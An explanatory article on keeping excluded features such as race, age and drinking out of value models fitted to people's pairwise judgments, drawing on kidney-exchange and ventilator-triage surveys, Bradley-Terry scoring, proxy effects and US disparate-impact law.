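# Keeping legally or morally excluded features out of values learned from human judgments

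## Learning values from judgments, and three ways to exclude a feature

Computers now help with decisions that depend on values as well as facts, such as which patient should receive a scarce organ. One way to supply the values is elicitation, in which researchers collect people's judgments about example cases and fit a statistical model that predicts which option people judge better. An organisation can then use this value model to guide decisions in new cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists settings where researchers have tried elicitation, including kidney allocation, donations to food banks, self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents, and the answers of large language models.

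People's judgments sometimes give weight to excluded features, which are facts about a person that law, policy or an accepted moral rule bars from influencing the decision. Race is the standard example. Age, disability and lifestyle are excluded in some settings and legitimate in others. A model that fits the judgments closely will reproduce whatever weight people gave to an excluded feature. The three main remedies are constraint-based exclusion, counterfactual fairness and post-hoc auditing.

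### From two patients to a value model

Two patients need a kidney, but only one is available. One patient is 30 years old and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. The other is 70 and had one drink a month. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, collected more than 8,000 choices between pairs of fictional patients like these.

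To turn such choices into a model, a researcher writes each patient as a list of features and each feature as a number: 1 for a patient who is 70 and 0 for one who is 30, 1 for heavy drinking and 0 for light. Each feature has a weight, which sets how far it moves a patient up or down. In the additive form, a patient's score is the sum of weight times feature:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature and each w is its weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights whose predicted choices best match the choices people made.

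Something still has to connect scores to choices, and Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model for this. It gives each option a positive score p and sets the option's chance of winning a comparison to its share of the two scores:

P(a beats b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

They illustrate it with three imaginary patients and 100 answers for each pair. Suppose 63 people prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. If a's score is 1.00, the best fit puts b at 0.57 and c at 0.40. The predicted chance of a beating b is then 1.00/1.57, or about 64%, against the 63% observed. The other two predictions are also off by about a point, because two adjustable numbers must fit three observations. Only the ratios between scores matter, so multiplying all three scores by ten would not change the predictions.

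The two formulas are consistent if the weighted sum is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry score. Suppose b differs from a only in heavy drinking, and c differs from a only in being 70. The weight on heavy drinking is then the natural logarithm of 0.57, about −0.56, and the weight on being 70 is about −0.92. A fourth patient, d, is 70 and drank heavily. The weights add up to −1.48, which gives a Bradley-Terry score of 0.23, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose a over d. Nobody compared a with d, and a value model is useful because it can fill such gaps. For the same reason, a weight that should not be there affects the score of every new patient with that feature.

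People's judgments don't always follow a weighted sum. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), half of the 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation applied thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some, for example, ignored waiting time until it reached about five years. Researchers have therefore tried more flexible models. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) compares Bradley-Terry with decision trees, random forests, neural networks and other models on kidney choices. The additive form does make excluded features easier to inspect, because if race is in the model, its weight is a single number that anyone can read.

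The format of the question also matters. Many of these studies use a forced choice, in which the respondent must favour one patient and cannot choose to treat both equally. Flanigan and Si show that the Bradley-Terry model then counts any indecision as random noise. They also prove that some preferences, including a preference for equal treatment, concern the whole pattern of decisions and may not show up in a single comparison. For example, a respondent may want kidneys to go to different groups in fair proportion but have no way to express that when choosing between two people. No number of pairwise answers would reveal the most extreme preferences of this kind, even to a researcher who suspected they existed.

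### Race, age and lifestyle

Race is the feature people agree on most. Almost all of Keswani and colleagues' participants volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant to who gets a kidney. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) report similar results from preliminary surveys, in which the vast majority also ruled out wealth, political beliefs and reliance on government assistance. Race may still affect people's choices, because what they say about a feature in general can differ from how they treat it when choosing between two particular patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count being able to compare the two among the benefits of building such models.

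Age partly stands in for expected benefit. Nearly all interviewees brought it up as relevant, mostly because younger patients would have more years to gain or would come through surgery better. Eight of the 20 used it as a proxy for life expectancy, and five worried about age discrimination. If age matters only through expected benefit, a model could use expected benefit instead of age. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose testing this by varying life expectancy independently of age. Any weight that remained on age would look like a preference for the young as such, which is much harder to defend under a rule against age discrimination.

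The public and hospitals differ on whether lifestyle should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that most kidney exchanges use medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. Most respondents in their surveys said that smoking and drug or alcohol abuse should also count, whether before or after the diagnosis. Keswani and colleagues found two reasons for this view. Some participants thought past drinking might predict how well a patient would look after the new kidney, while others thought that people who had ignored warnings should be held responsible. A fitted weight on drinking combines these reasons into one number, so a hospital that accepted the medical reason but rejected the punitive one could not separate them without asking new questions.

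### Direct weight and proxy effect

An excluded feature can influence a model through a direct weight or a proxy effect. If race has a direct weight, two patients who match in everything but race get different scores. If the builders delete race, some of its influence can survive as a proxy effect, through permitted features that correlate with it. The distinction comes from *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020), which studies predictions about defendants awaiting trial, where a prior criminal record can carry part of the influence of race. Fagan (2025) gives the plainer example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but rejects applicants for having attended a particular high school.

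A proxy effect can enter a value model through the judges or through the analyst. Judges who cannot see a patient's race may still react to a postcode, which correlates with race and wealth. If the judges did see race and responded to it, an analyst who then drops race from the model can cause the fitting procedure to shift part of its weight to postcode. A survey designer can prevent this second problem by pairing every value of one feature with every value of the others, so that no other feature in the questions correlates with race. Among real patients, however, postcode still correlates with race, so a weight on postcode will affect racial groups unevenly once a hospital uses the model.

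Not everyone uses "proxy" in this statistical sense. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys definitions based on correlation, causation, or intent to discriminate. A proxy effect in Yang and Dobbie's sense does not require intent.

United States law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but burdens one protected group more, without sufficient justification. These legal categories match the statistical ones only loosely. A direct weight on race looks like disparate treatment, but a proxy effect is at most a starting point for a disparate-impact claim, because the standard does not forbid every unequal effect, as Harvard's environmental and energy law programme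 (EELP) explains. A claimant generally has to show that a particular policy caused the group significant harm and, if the policy's goals are legitimate, that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve those goals. This law mostly does not cover lifestyle. The list of protected traits in the UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration Part 2* (2025) includes age and disability but no habit such as smoking, so the case for excluding a habit usually rests on medical policy or ethics.

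In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS (2026), the US health department, announced the same change to its Title VI regulations in July 2026, which affects hospitals that take federal money. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out to its clients in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* that employers still face disparate-impact suits under a different part of the Act.

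### Where exclusion can happen

Building a value model offers five points at which someone can act against an excluded feature:

1. **Choosing the questions.** The researcher decides which facts the example cases mention at all.
2. **Hiding facts from the judges.** Real case files may record race or age, and someone can strike these out before the judges read them.
3. **Fitting.** The analyst decides which features may carry weight, and how much.
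4. **Predicting.** The finished weights meet a new person. Yang and Dobbie treat this step separately from fitting because an analyst can use a feature in one and withhold it from the other.
5. **Checking afterwards.** An auditor tests the finished model and, if necessary, changes it.

Constraint-based exclusion uses a rule to block the feature, and the rule can apply at any of the first four points. Freedman and colleagues applied one to the questions. They first asked people which features ought to count, then described their fictional patients using only the features that passed. Another rule, known as blinding, hides the feature from the judges. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare blinding to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. An analyst can also drop the feature from the model, or keep it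 and cap its weight.

Counterfactual fairness is a requirement on the score itself. A person's score must be the same as it would have been if their excluded feature, and everything that feature causes, had been different. Changing only the race entry in a patient's file from black to white therefore doesn't test whether a score meets the requirement. If a black patient joined the waiting list late because she had worse access to doctors, and her race was a cause of that, the comparison is with a white patient who joined earlier. Someone has to state what race causes before anyone can apply the requirement, so most of the work is done at the fitting stage, when the analyst decides what the score may draw on. The prediction for each new person must then be made in line with that decision.

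A post-hoc audit starts from an existing model. In the basic version, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, the auditor compares a black patient's probability of getting a kidney with a white patient's, other features being equal, and then corrects the model for the difference. This requires knowing each patient's race. The law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. Hospitals can keep race in their records for audits while hiding it from the people who judge the cases.

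### Why a judgment is not an outcome

Yang and Dobbie's algorithms predict an outcome, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. Whether a released defendant appears in court shows whether the prediction was right. A value model's output can't be checked this way, because its labels, the answers it is trained to reproduce, are themselves people's judgments, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. How long the transplant lasts doesn't show whether the choice was fair. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention the view that moral questions, unlike diagnoses, have no objectively correct answers. Even if moral questions do have correct answers, the practical problem is the same, since no instrument measures them.

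Accuracy means something different when a model learns values. An analyst predicting missed court dates can count the extra wrong predictions that come from leaving race out. But if the people making the judgments were prejudiced, a value model that copies their prejudice will predict their next judgments better than one that doesn't, so a fall in accuracy may only show that the exclusion is working. The difference is not absolute, because records of outcomes can also contain judgments. Yang and Dobbie warn that an arrest record may partly reflect racial bias in policing. Value models also rely on some facts, such as how many years a 70-year-old gains from a transplant, which should come from medical records.

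A value model cannot be checked against an outcome, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg correct it against the judges' considered views. Most people who favour one race in a particular choice will agree, when asked directly, that race should not count, so removing race from the model follows their own view. The method works much less well for drinking, because many people who give a patient lower priority for drinking believe it should count, and a hospital that excludes it overrules them.

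## The kidney exchange study: asking people which features may count

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. There are often several ways to arrange the swaps, and a computer program picks one by following priorities that committees usually set. Freedman and colleagues wanted to learn these priorities from the public instead, starting with a vote on which features of a patient could count. They call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange.

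### The vote on features

In the first survey, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, imagined a country drawing up a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each named four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. The researchers left the questions open-ended so that their own ideas would not limit the answers. Two of them then sorted the answers into categories and dropped any factor that exchanges already use, such as medical compatibility. These are the counts they published:

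| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour (such as diet, exercise, drinking) | 53 | 5 |
| General health (illness unrelated to the kidneys) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (length and quality of life) | 8 | 1 |
| Societal contribution | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude (mental readiness for surgery) | 6 | 0 |

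The researchers kept a category if more answers were for it than against it, and race failed this test. The published papers report that most participants found race unacceptable, but they give no count. Freedman's (2017) thesis on the same data, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, explains that the count is missing because the researchers discarded every category that people had mainly named as one to exclude.

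They then narrowed the list again to the three most popular categories, because the count fell sharply from 44 for general health to 18 for dependents. This also kept the next survey short. Three features with two values each make eight possible patients and 28 pairs, which participants finished in seven minutes on average. Using all eight categories would have made 256 patients and 32,640 pairs.

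### Twenty-eight choices between eight patients

In the second survey, 289 new participants chose between the two patients in each of 28 pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The researchers made the younger patients 30 rather than 20 so that the heavy drinkers would not also be breaking the law. They specified that the drinking took place before the diagnosis, since drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. They also told participants that both patients came from the same neighbourhood and had joined the list at the same time, so participants could not treat neighbourhood as a clue to race or wealth.

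The table shows the share of comparisons that each patient won, followed by two sets of Bradley-Terry scores. The direct scores come from a model with one parameter for each of the eight patients, and the additive scores come from a model with one weight per feature.

| Patient | Chosen | Direct score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
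| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The additive column here differs from the published one, which appears to be out of order. Both the 2018 conference paper and the 2020 journal article by Freedman and colleagues list 0.13 for the young light drinker with cancer and 0.29 for the young, healthy heavy drinker. When weights add on a logarithmic scale, the scores multiply, so a young heavy drinker with cancer should get 0.13 × 0.29, or 0.038, but the printed figure is 0.089. The rows are probably in order of popularity, while the additive scores are in order of the patients' ID numbers. When each score is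 matched to the right patient, all eight fit factors of about 0.29 for cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for being 70. The error doesn't affect the study's simulations, which used the direct scores.

In both sets of scores, being 70 lowered a patient's score more than heavy drinking did, and heavy drinking lowered it more than cancer did. Freedman's thesis also gives the counts for every pair, which show more than the scores do. When two patients differed only in age, between 92% and 95% of participants chose the younger one. These percentages don't measure how strong the preference was, because participants had to choose, and someone who cared slightly about age had to answer the same way as someone who cared a great deal. Pairs with a trade-off are more informative. When the choice was between a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily and a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank, 180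 people chose the younger patient and 109 chose the older one.

The model fits one pair badly. Participants chose a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer over a healthy, light-drinking 70-year-old by 151 votes to 138, or 52%, but the direct scores predict about 34% and so rank the 70-year-old higher. The direct scores don't assume that drawbacks add up, so that assumption can't explain the error. A more likely cause is that the model uses one set of scores for everybody. If many participants put age first and looked at the other features only when the ages matched, and many others put drinking first, the pooled scores describe neither group well.

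Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to represent such disagreement by fitting a distribution of weights to the same answers. Each time a new patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the program draws a new set of weights. In simulations, this gave patients kidneys in an order closer to the preferences expressed by the drawn weights, without reducing the number of patients who could be matched. But this method would make an excluded feature harder to remove. Suppose the survey had included race, and some participants had favoured white patients while others had favoured black patients. The average weight on race could then be zero even though individual draws favoured one group or the other. To exclude race, an analyst would have to set both the average and the spread of its weight to zero.

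### Using the scores only to break ties

Freedman and colleagues also put a second limit on the learned values by using the scores only to break ties between arrangements that give kidneys to as many patients as possible. For example, an exchange might have three pairs. The first and third each have a patient with blood type B and a donor with type A, while the second has a type A patient and a type B donor. The second pair can swap with the first or the third but not both, so two patients get kidneys and one goes without either way. An ordinary program picks between the two arrangements arbitrarily, while the modified program picks the one whose patients have the higher total score.

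It does this in two steps. First it treats all patients as equal and finds the largest number who can receive a kidney, Q. Then it searches again, now using the scores:

maximise the sum of the matched patients' scores, provided that at least Q patients are matched

The condition is there because participants only compared patients two at a time. Their answers show how often people prefer a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old, but not how many 70-year-olds they would leave without a kidney to save one 30-year-old. Without the condition, the program could have made the absurd choice of passing over seven patients to save one, because the top patient's score is 1.00 and the other seven scores in the table add up to only 0.48. The condition rules out such a trade whichever feature caused the difference in scores, so it also limits the damage from a weight that should not be there.

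Tie-breaking can still change who gets a kidney. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each program. Both programs matched about 62% of pairs overall. The ordinary program matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the modified one matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match (those with a type O patient or a type AB donor). Other pairs usually found a match under either program. A weight that only breaks ties could therefore determine whether a 70-year-old with type O blood gets a kidney or stays on dialysis.

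In a further simulation, the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers, running from 1 down to 0.993 in steps of 0.001, and kept the patients in the same order. The results hardly changed. In a tie-breaking system like this, a hospital uneasy about age would achieve less than it might expect by shrinking age's weight instead of removing it. A much smaller weight could change how age trades off against cancer or drinking, but it would still put a 30-year-old ahead of a 70-year-old who matched in everything else, because any advantage is enough to settle a tie.

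### How well the vote worked as a filter

The vote excluded race, as the researchers wanted. The patient descriptions in the second survey therefore didn't mention it, and the model could not learn a direct weight on it. The researchers write that the algorithm might have learned to use race if the descriptions had included it, and they concede that leaving it out does not rule out "more subtle and hidden forms of bias". Drinking habits or general health could still correlate with race among real patients. The simulation results include match rates by type of patient and by blood type but not by race, so they don't show whether the new priorities would have left one racial group worse off.

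Because the study left race out of its questions, it also can't show how much race would have swayed people. Later surveys that ask people to list irrelevant features can't show this either. To find out, a researcher would have to include race in the questions and then keep those answers out of the model that guides decisions.

Age and drinking passed the vote easily. The count for age is hard to interpret, however, because the survey used age as an example. According to the wording in Freedman's thesis, the example appeared both in the question about what ought to count and in the question about what ought not to count. But the first question came a page earlier, and someone who had just named age as relevant had no reason to name it again as irrelevant. The researchers accept that the example probably led more people to include age. They chose it because age had come up often in informal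 trials and already played some part in allocation policy.

Age would probably have passed even without the example. Wording alone is unlikely to explain a margin of 80 to 10, and almost everyone Keswani and colleagues interviewed brought up age unprompted. But the example does make the size of the count less reliable. Only nine answers in the first survey mentioned a patient's expected future, eight of them in favour of using it, although gaining more years of life is one of the main reasons people give for favouring the young. Without the example, some participants might have written "life expectancy" instead of age, and the second survey might have described patients by the years they stood to gain.

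The makeup of the electorate is a bigger problem. Participants in the first survey were between 22 and 64, so nobody who voted on age was as old as the 70-year-old patients in the second survey. According to the thesis, nearly half of the study's participants were between 26 and 35, and almost three quarters were white. Rules against discrimination exist partly because a majority may be content to disadvantage a group it doesn't belong to, and a majority vote offers that group little protection. The filter worked for race because most participants already agreed with the rule against using it. Most of them rejected a rule against using age, so the filter could not have enforced one, although United States policy does limit the use of age in kidney allocation.

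The majority rule would also have admitted criminal record, by nine answers to four, and societal contribution, by seven to three. Both dropped out only because too few people mentioned them. An open-ended survey records only what comes to mind, and the researchers suggest that perhaps 30 participants would have approved of using criminal record if asked directly. More might have objected, too. The thesis reports that 69% of respondents thought criminal record should be included, but that is nine of 13 answers in a survey of 100 people.

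Criminal record returned in later research, when Keswani and colleagues included a patient's past serious crimes in their comparisons. They cited the 2020 study as evidence that the public thinks such things relevant. Some of their interviewees agreed. Others objected that criminal record had nothing to do with medicine, or that using it would carry society's existing biases into the allocation of kidneys. The last objection matters for the filter because, if policing treats racial groups differently, a weight on criminal record brings back some of the influence of race as a proxy effect, even though participants had voted race out. Nothing obvious prompts people to notice this when they vote on features one at a time.

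Freedman writes in the thesis that "morality is not determined by popular vote" and calls for a separate supervisory system to stop an algorithm from learning racial bias. Freedman also gives policy-makers the job of blocking features that are open to prejudice. John Dickerson, a co-author of the 2020 study, likewise said in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* that he didn't think any of the team wanted to crowdsource organ allocation entirely. A sounder version of the filter would start from a list of features that law or policy bars, whatever the public thinks. Researchers could then ask every participant about every remaining feature, so that a handful of spontaneous mentions could not decide which ones count.

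### When a feature has no single weight

Setting a learned feature's weight to zero excludes it from an additive model, but this relies on people using each feature in the same way for every patient. Keswani and colleagues doubted that people do. In 2024 they interviewed 20 adults in the United States, asking each to choose between patients in three pairs and explain their reasons as they went. Ten people used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For some others, how much one feature mattered depended on another feature.

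Two interviewees, for instance, said that a patient's children should count only if the children were young or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign of young children. Suppose such a person gives one point for having children if the patient is 30 and no points if the patient is 70. Age has no weight of its own here, since a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old without children get the same score. Yet a 30-year-old parent still beats a 70-year-old parent by a point. In symbols, the score contains a term of this kind:

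w × (patient is young) × (patient has children)

An analyst who deletes only the separate weight on age would leave this term in place. Age is fully excluded only if changing it never changes the score, whatever the values of the other features. An additive model meets this requirement when its weight on age is zero, but in a model with conditional rules, the analyst has to check every rule that uses age.

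Once age is removed from the rule, the analyst has to decide how many points having children should be worth. The interviewee gave one point to some parents and none to others, depending on the patient's age. If the analyst refits the model without age, every parent will get a bonus somewhere in between, which the interviewee never endorsed. Going back to the interviewee would work better. The patient's age was a proxy for the children's ages, so asking about those directly would capture the concern without using the patient's age.

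*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* shows a similar pattern in a fitted model. The model transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then adds up the results. How it transforms one feature can depend on another. In the model fitted to one participant in an earlier kidney survey, the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The first dependent made a big difference, and a second made much less.

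Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees thought that counting dependents at all was unfair to people without children. A hospital that agreed would have to do more here than delete the points for dependents, because the number of dependents would still determine whether life expectancy counted. Two patients who stood to gain the same number of years could still get different scores if only one had a child.

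The hospital would not have noticed this by checking the model's accuracy. For that participant, the model with conditional rules predicted 78% of choices correctly, against 76% for a standard additive model. Averaged over all participants, the gap was zero in one of the two surveys tested and one percentage point in the other. An additive model can predict people's choices almost as well while misrepresenting which cases a feature influences. The weight of an excluded feature is easy to read off, but it describes the model, and the people whose judgments were used to build it may have used the feature differently.

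Two interviewees who worried about age discrimination suggested giving lower priority only to patients who were much older than the rest. Freedman and colleagues' survey could not have detected this view, because all its patients were either 30 or 70. A steady decline in priority with age and a sudden drop at 65 would produce the same answers, but they would have very different consequences for a 50-year-old. The drinking feature has the same problem, because the survey included nothing between one drink a month and five a day. Dickerson raised the question of thresholds in the interview with The Outline, wondering how many hamburgers and beers it would take before a patient's lifestyle counted as bad enough to matter. The researchers say that a real exchange would need more than two values for features such as age. Exclusion would also require more values, because a policy may allow some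 uses of age and forbid others, and a single yes-or-no feature can't separate them.

Four of the 20 interviewees also changed their minds about which features were relevant while explaining their reasons. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then counted them when comparing two particular patients, as a sign of the quality of life each would have. Six expressed doubt about their own decisions, which a forced choice records as if they had been sure. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models with people on similar dilemmas, treats such indecision as worth measuring in itself. Freedman and colleagues asked about features first and patients second, with different people each time, so nobody could revise a vote after seeing what it meant for a patient. Asking the same people about features again after the comparisons would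 show which exclusions they still supported. Their answers could change whether the model includes drinking or dependents, though not whether it includes a feature that the law bars.

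## Transplant and ventilator surveys: what people say should count, and what sways them

Researchers can ask people which patient features should count, and can also have them choose between patients who differ in a feature that policy forbids. Comparing the answers with the choices shows whether people reject a feature that still influences them. Few people defend using race when asked directly, but a sizeable minority use it when choosing between patients. Most people openly defend using age and drinking.

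### What people say when asked

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe early surveys by their group at Duke University, in which most participants rejected race but accepted drinking as a factor in deciding who gets a transplant. Almost all participants also accepted urgency, waiting time, the likely success of the transplant, current health, age, life expectancy, and quality of life afterwards. They disagreed about mental health, criminal record, and how many children or elderly relatives a patient looks after. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give no sample size or percentages, and they warn that people in another sample might answer differently.

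A British survey provides figures. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked 525 UK residents to imagine a hospital with too few ventilators for its COVID-19 patients. Each person typed five features that a doctor should consider and five that it would be wrong to consider. These are the shares of participants who named some of them:

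| Feature | Should be considered | Should not be considered |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 81% | 19% |
| General health | 73% | 8% |
| Dependents | 36% | 7% |
| Gender | 8% | 45% |
| Economic status | 5% | 41% |
| Criminal history | 5% | 5% |
| Race | 4% | 56% |
| Disability | 3% | 6% |

The 44% who didn't list race as irrelevant may not have favoured using it, since people had only five spaces and wrote what came to mind. Only about 20 people named race as relevant. Some of them may have been thinking of the higher death rates among minorities, which would be a reason to help minority patients.

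The figure for age conflicts with guidance from the British Medical Association (BMA), which tells doctors not to base these decisions on age or disability. The figure may be too high, because the instructions used age as their example, as did Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey. People also seem to have used age mainly as a stand-in for medical considerations, since 64% of their explanations of why it mattered cited factors such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery.

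Chan and colleagues then asked 505 other people to rate 30 features from −3 (counts strongly against the patient) to +3 (counts strongly in favour). More than three quarters gave a neutral answer for belonging to a minority race and for being female. Being older than the other patient got an average rating of +0.47, slightly in the older patient's favour, and only 21% said it should count against the patient. The first survey had shown that people thought age was relevant, but not whether it should count for or against a patient.

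Other question formats produced a strong preference for the young. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, let 763 UK residents choose between two patients or toss a coin. The table compares their result with the ratings and with the kidney study, where participants had to pick someone:

| Study | Format | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, ventilators | Rate being older from −3 to +3 | 21% counted it against the patient |
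| Wilkinson and colleagues, ventilators | Choose a patient or toss a coin | 71–79% chose the younger |
| Freedman and colleagues, kidneys | Choose a patient | 92–95% chose the younger |

The studies also differ in country, medical resource and the ages they compared, so the format can't explain the whole gap. But a hospital that relied on ratings alone might conclude that the public doesn't penalise age. If it then trained a value model on choices between patients, the model could learn a heavy weight against older people. Chan and colleagues raise the same worry about disability. Only 20% of their participants said that being disabled should count against a patient, but the 43% who were neutral might still have passed over a disabled patient if forced to choose.

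### When people know the patients' race

Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022), in *Race and resource allocation*, stated the patients' race openly. They surveyed 2,580 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Half decided who should get a ventilator and half who should get a vaccine, and everyone could toss a coin instead of choosing. After some purely medical comparisons, the researchers added race, sex or obesity as a further difference between the patients. People assigned to race first read a reminder about racial inequality in COVID-19 deaths. They then compared a white patient with a black patient in the United States, or with a patient from an ethnic minority in the United Kingdom. When the medical risks were equal, they answered as follows:

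| Decision | Minority patient | Coin toss | White patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, all participants | 43.6% | 49.2% | 7.2% |
| Ventilator, all participants | 14.8% | 68.9% | 16.2% |
| Ventilator, UK minority participants | 24.4% | 72.1% | 3.5% |
| Ventilator, UK white participants | 13.0% | 73.2% | 13.8% |

When two patients who needed a ventilator differed only in race, 31% of participants picked one of them instead of choosing a coin toss. Some of this is noise, since about 17% also picked someone when the researchers described no difference between the patients. Minority and white patients were picked almost equally often, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted without the coin tosses would give white patients a 52% chance of being picked over minority patients, and the weight on race would look negligible. The weight would look different in another sample, because minority participants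 in the UK who picked someone nearly always picked the minority patient.

Medical differences mattered much more. Only 12.4% gave the ventilator to a minority patient whose chance of survival was ten percentage points lower. Support for using race also depends on what it is weighed against. Kappes and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 74% to 85% of Americans supported vaccine priority for black, Hispanic and Native American people. In their own survey, fewer than half chose the minority patient for a vaccine even when the risks were equal.

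In *Who's to Blame?*, Sylvester and Haeder (2025) signalled race less openly, through patients' names. In spring 2022 they asked 4,177 Americans about four people who needed transplants: a man with genetic kidney disease, a coal miner with black lung disease, an unvaccinated COVID-19 patient who needed a lung, and a person with alcohol use disorder who needed a liver. The names, which an earlier study had tested as signals of race or ethnicity, were Ronny Nielsen, DeShawn Washington, Luis Hernandez and Yang Chen. Respondents rated whether each person should be eligible, on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not".

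Respondents generally put the miner first, then the kidney patient, the COVID-19 patient, and the person with alcohol use disorder, according to *Does Someone With Alcohol Use Disorder Deserve A New Liver?* (2025), a Texas A&M University news article about the study. The article also reports no general effect of race, though the differences that did appear slightly favoured minorities. *Assessing the Effect of Deservingness Cues on Tolerance for Administrative Burdens* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another policy area, where race had very limited effects and life circumstances had consistently larger ones.

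The transplant result is reassuring about race, but a value model faces a harder test. Respondents could declare all four people eligible, so the survey might have missed a slight racial preference that only affects the outcome of close choices. The ranking by life circumstances is also hard to interpret, because the four cases involved different illnesses and three different organs. Blame probably contributed to the low rating for alcohol use disorder, but people may also have expected that patient to benefit less from a liver transplant.

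### What people may hide

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. It is a particular problem for open questions about race, because almost everyone knows the approved answer.

Putting race into a choice doesn't fully solve the problem, because when race is the only difference between two patients, a participant can guess what the researchers are studying and choose a coin toss as the safe answer. Gollust and Lynch (2011), in *Who Deserves Health Care?*, ran three experiments in a nationally representative US survey about paying for medical care. Respondents were reluctant to blame people or deny them support in response to explicit racial cues. That could mean they weren't prejudiced, or that the explicit cues made them more careful about how they answered.

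Kappes and colleagues used the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire designed to detect covert prejudice, to look for attitudes that such caution might hide. About 27% of participants scored above the researchers' threshold for endorsing modern racism. The higher people scored, the less they favoured minority patients, and the researchers conclude that covert attitudes explain some of the opposition to using race. But on average, high scorers gave race no weight for either ventilators or vaccines, while low scorers ignored it for ventilators and favoured minorities for vaccines. The scale therefore mainly separated people who would use race to help minorities from people who wouldn't use it at all, and it didn't reveal a group that favoured white patients on average.

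People are less likely to be guarded when a survey gives a patient's name than when it states the patient's race, but they may overlook the name or take it as a sign of class as well as race. If changing the name has no effect, it may have been too weak a signal. A researcher could estimate how much people hide the influence of race on their answers by randomly assigning some to see the patient's race stated and others to see only a name.

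Social desirability bias is less of a problem for someone building a value model than for a psychologist studying prejudice. If respondents suppress a racial preference, the model learns from answers that leave it out, which is what the builder wants. The risk comes from questions that only hint at race. People who are careful when they read "black patient" may be less careful when they read a postcode, and the model could then learn their racial preference with postcode as a proxy.

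People have less reason to hide a low opinion of drinkers. *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation* (Sypek, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 1,082 Australians ranked 29 principles for allocating kidneys. Equal access for men and women scored 94 out of 100 for importance. The list didn't cover drinking or smoking, but many people commented that patients with unhealthy habits should get lower priority. Some wanted to penalise antisocial behaviour, which they took to include having tattoos.

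### Correcting people by their own standards

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg base their argument for removing bias on how people criticise each other's moral judgments. We object to a judgment when it comes from ignorance, confusion or prejudice, so we already accept that such judgments are faulty. Correcting them applies people's own standards rather than new ones. A precedent is US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say later research supported him, and they want to make the same kind of prediction about kidney transplants.

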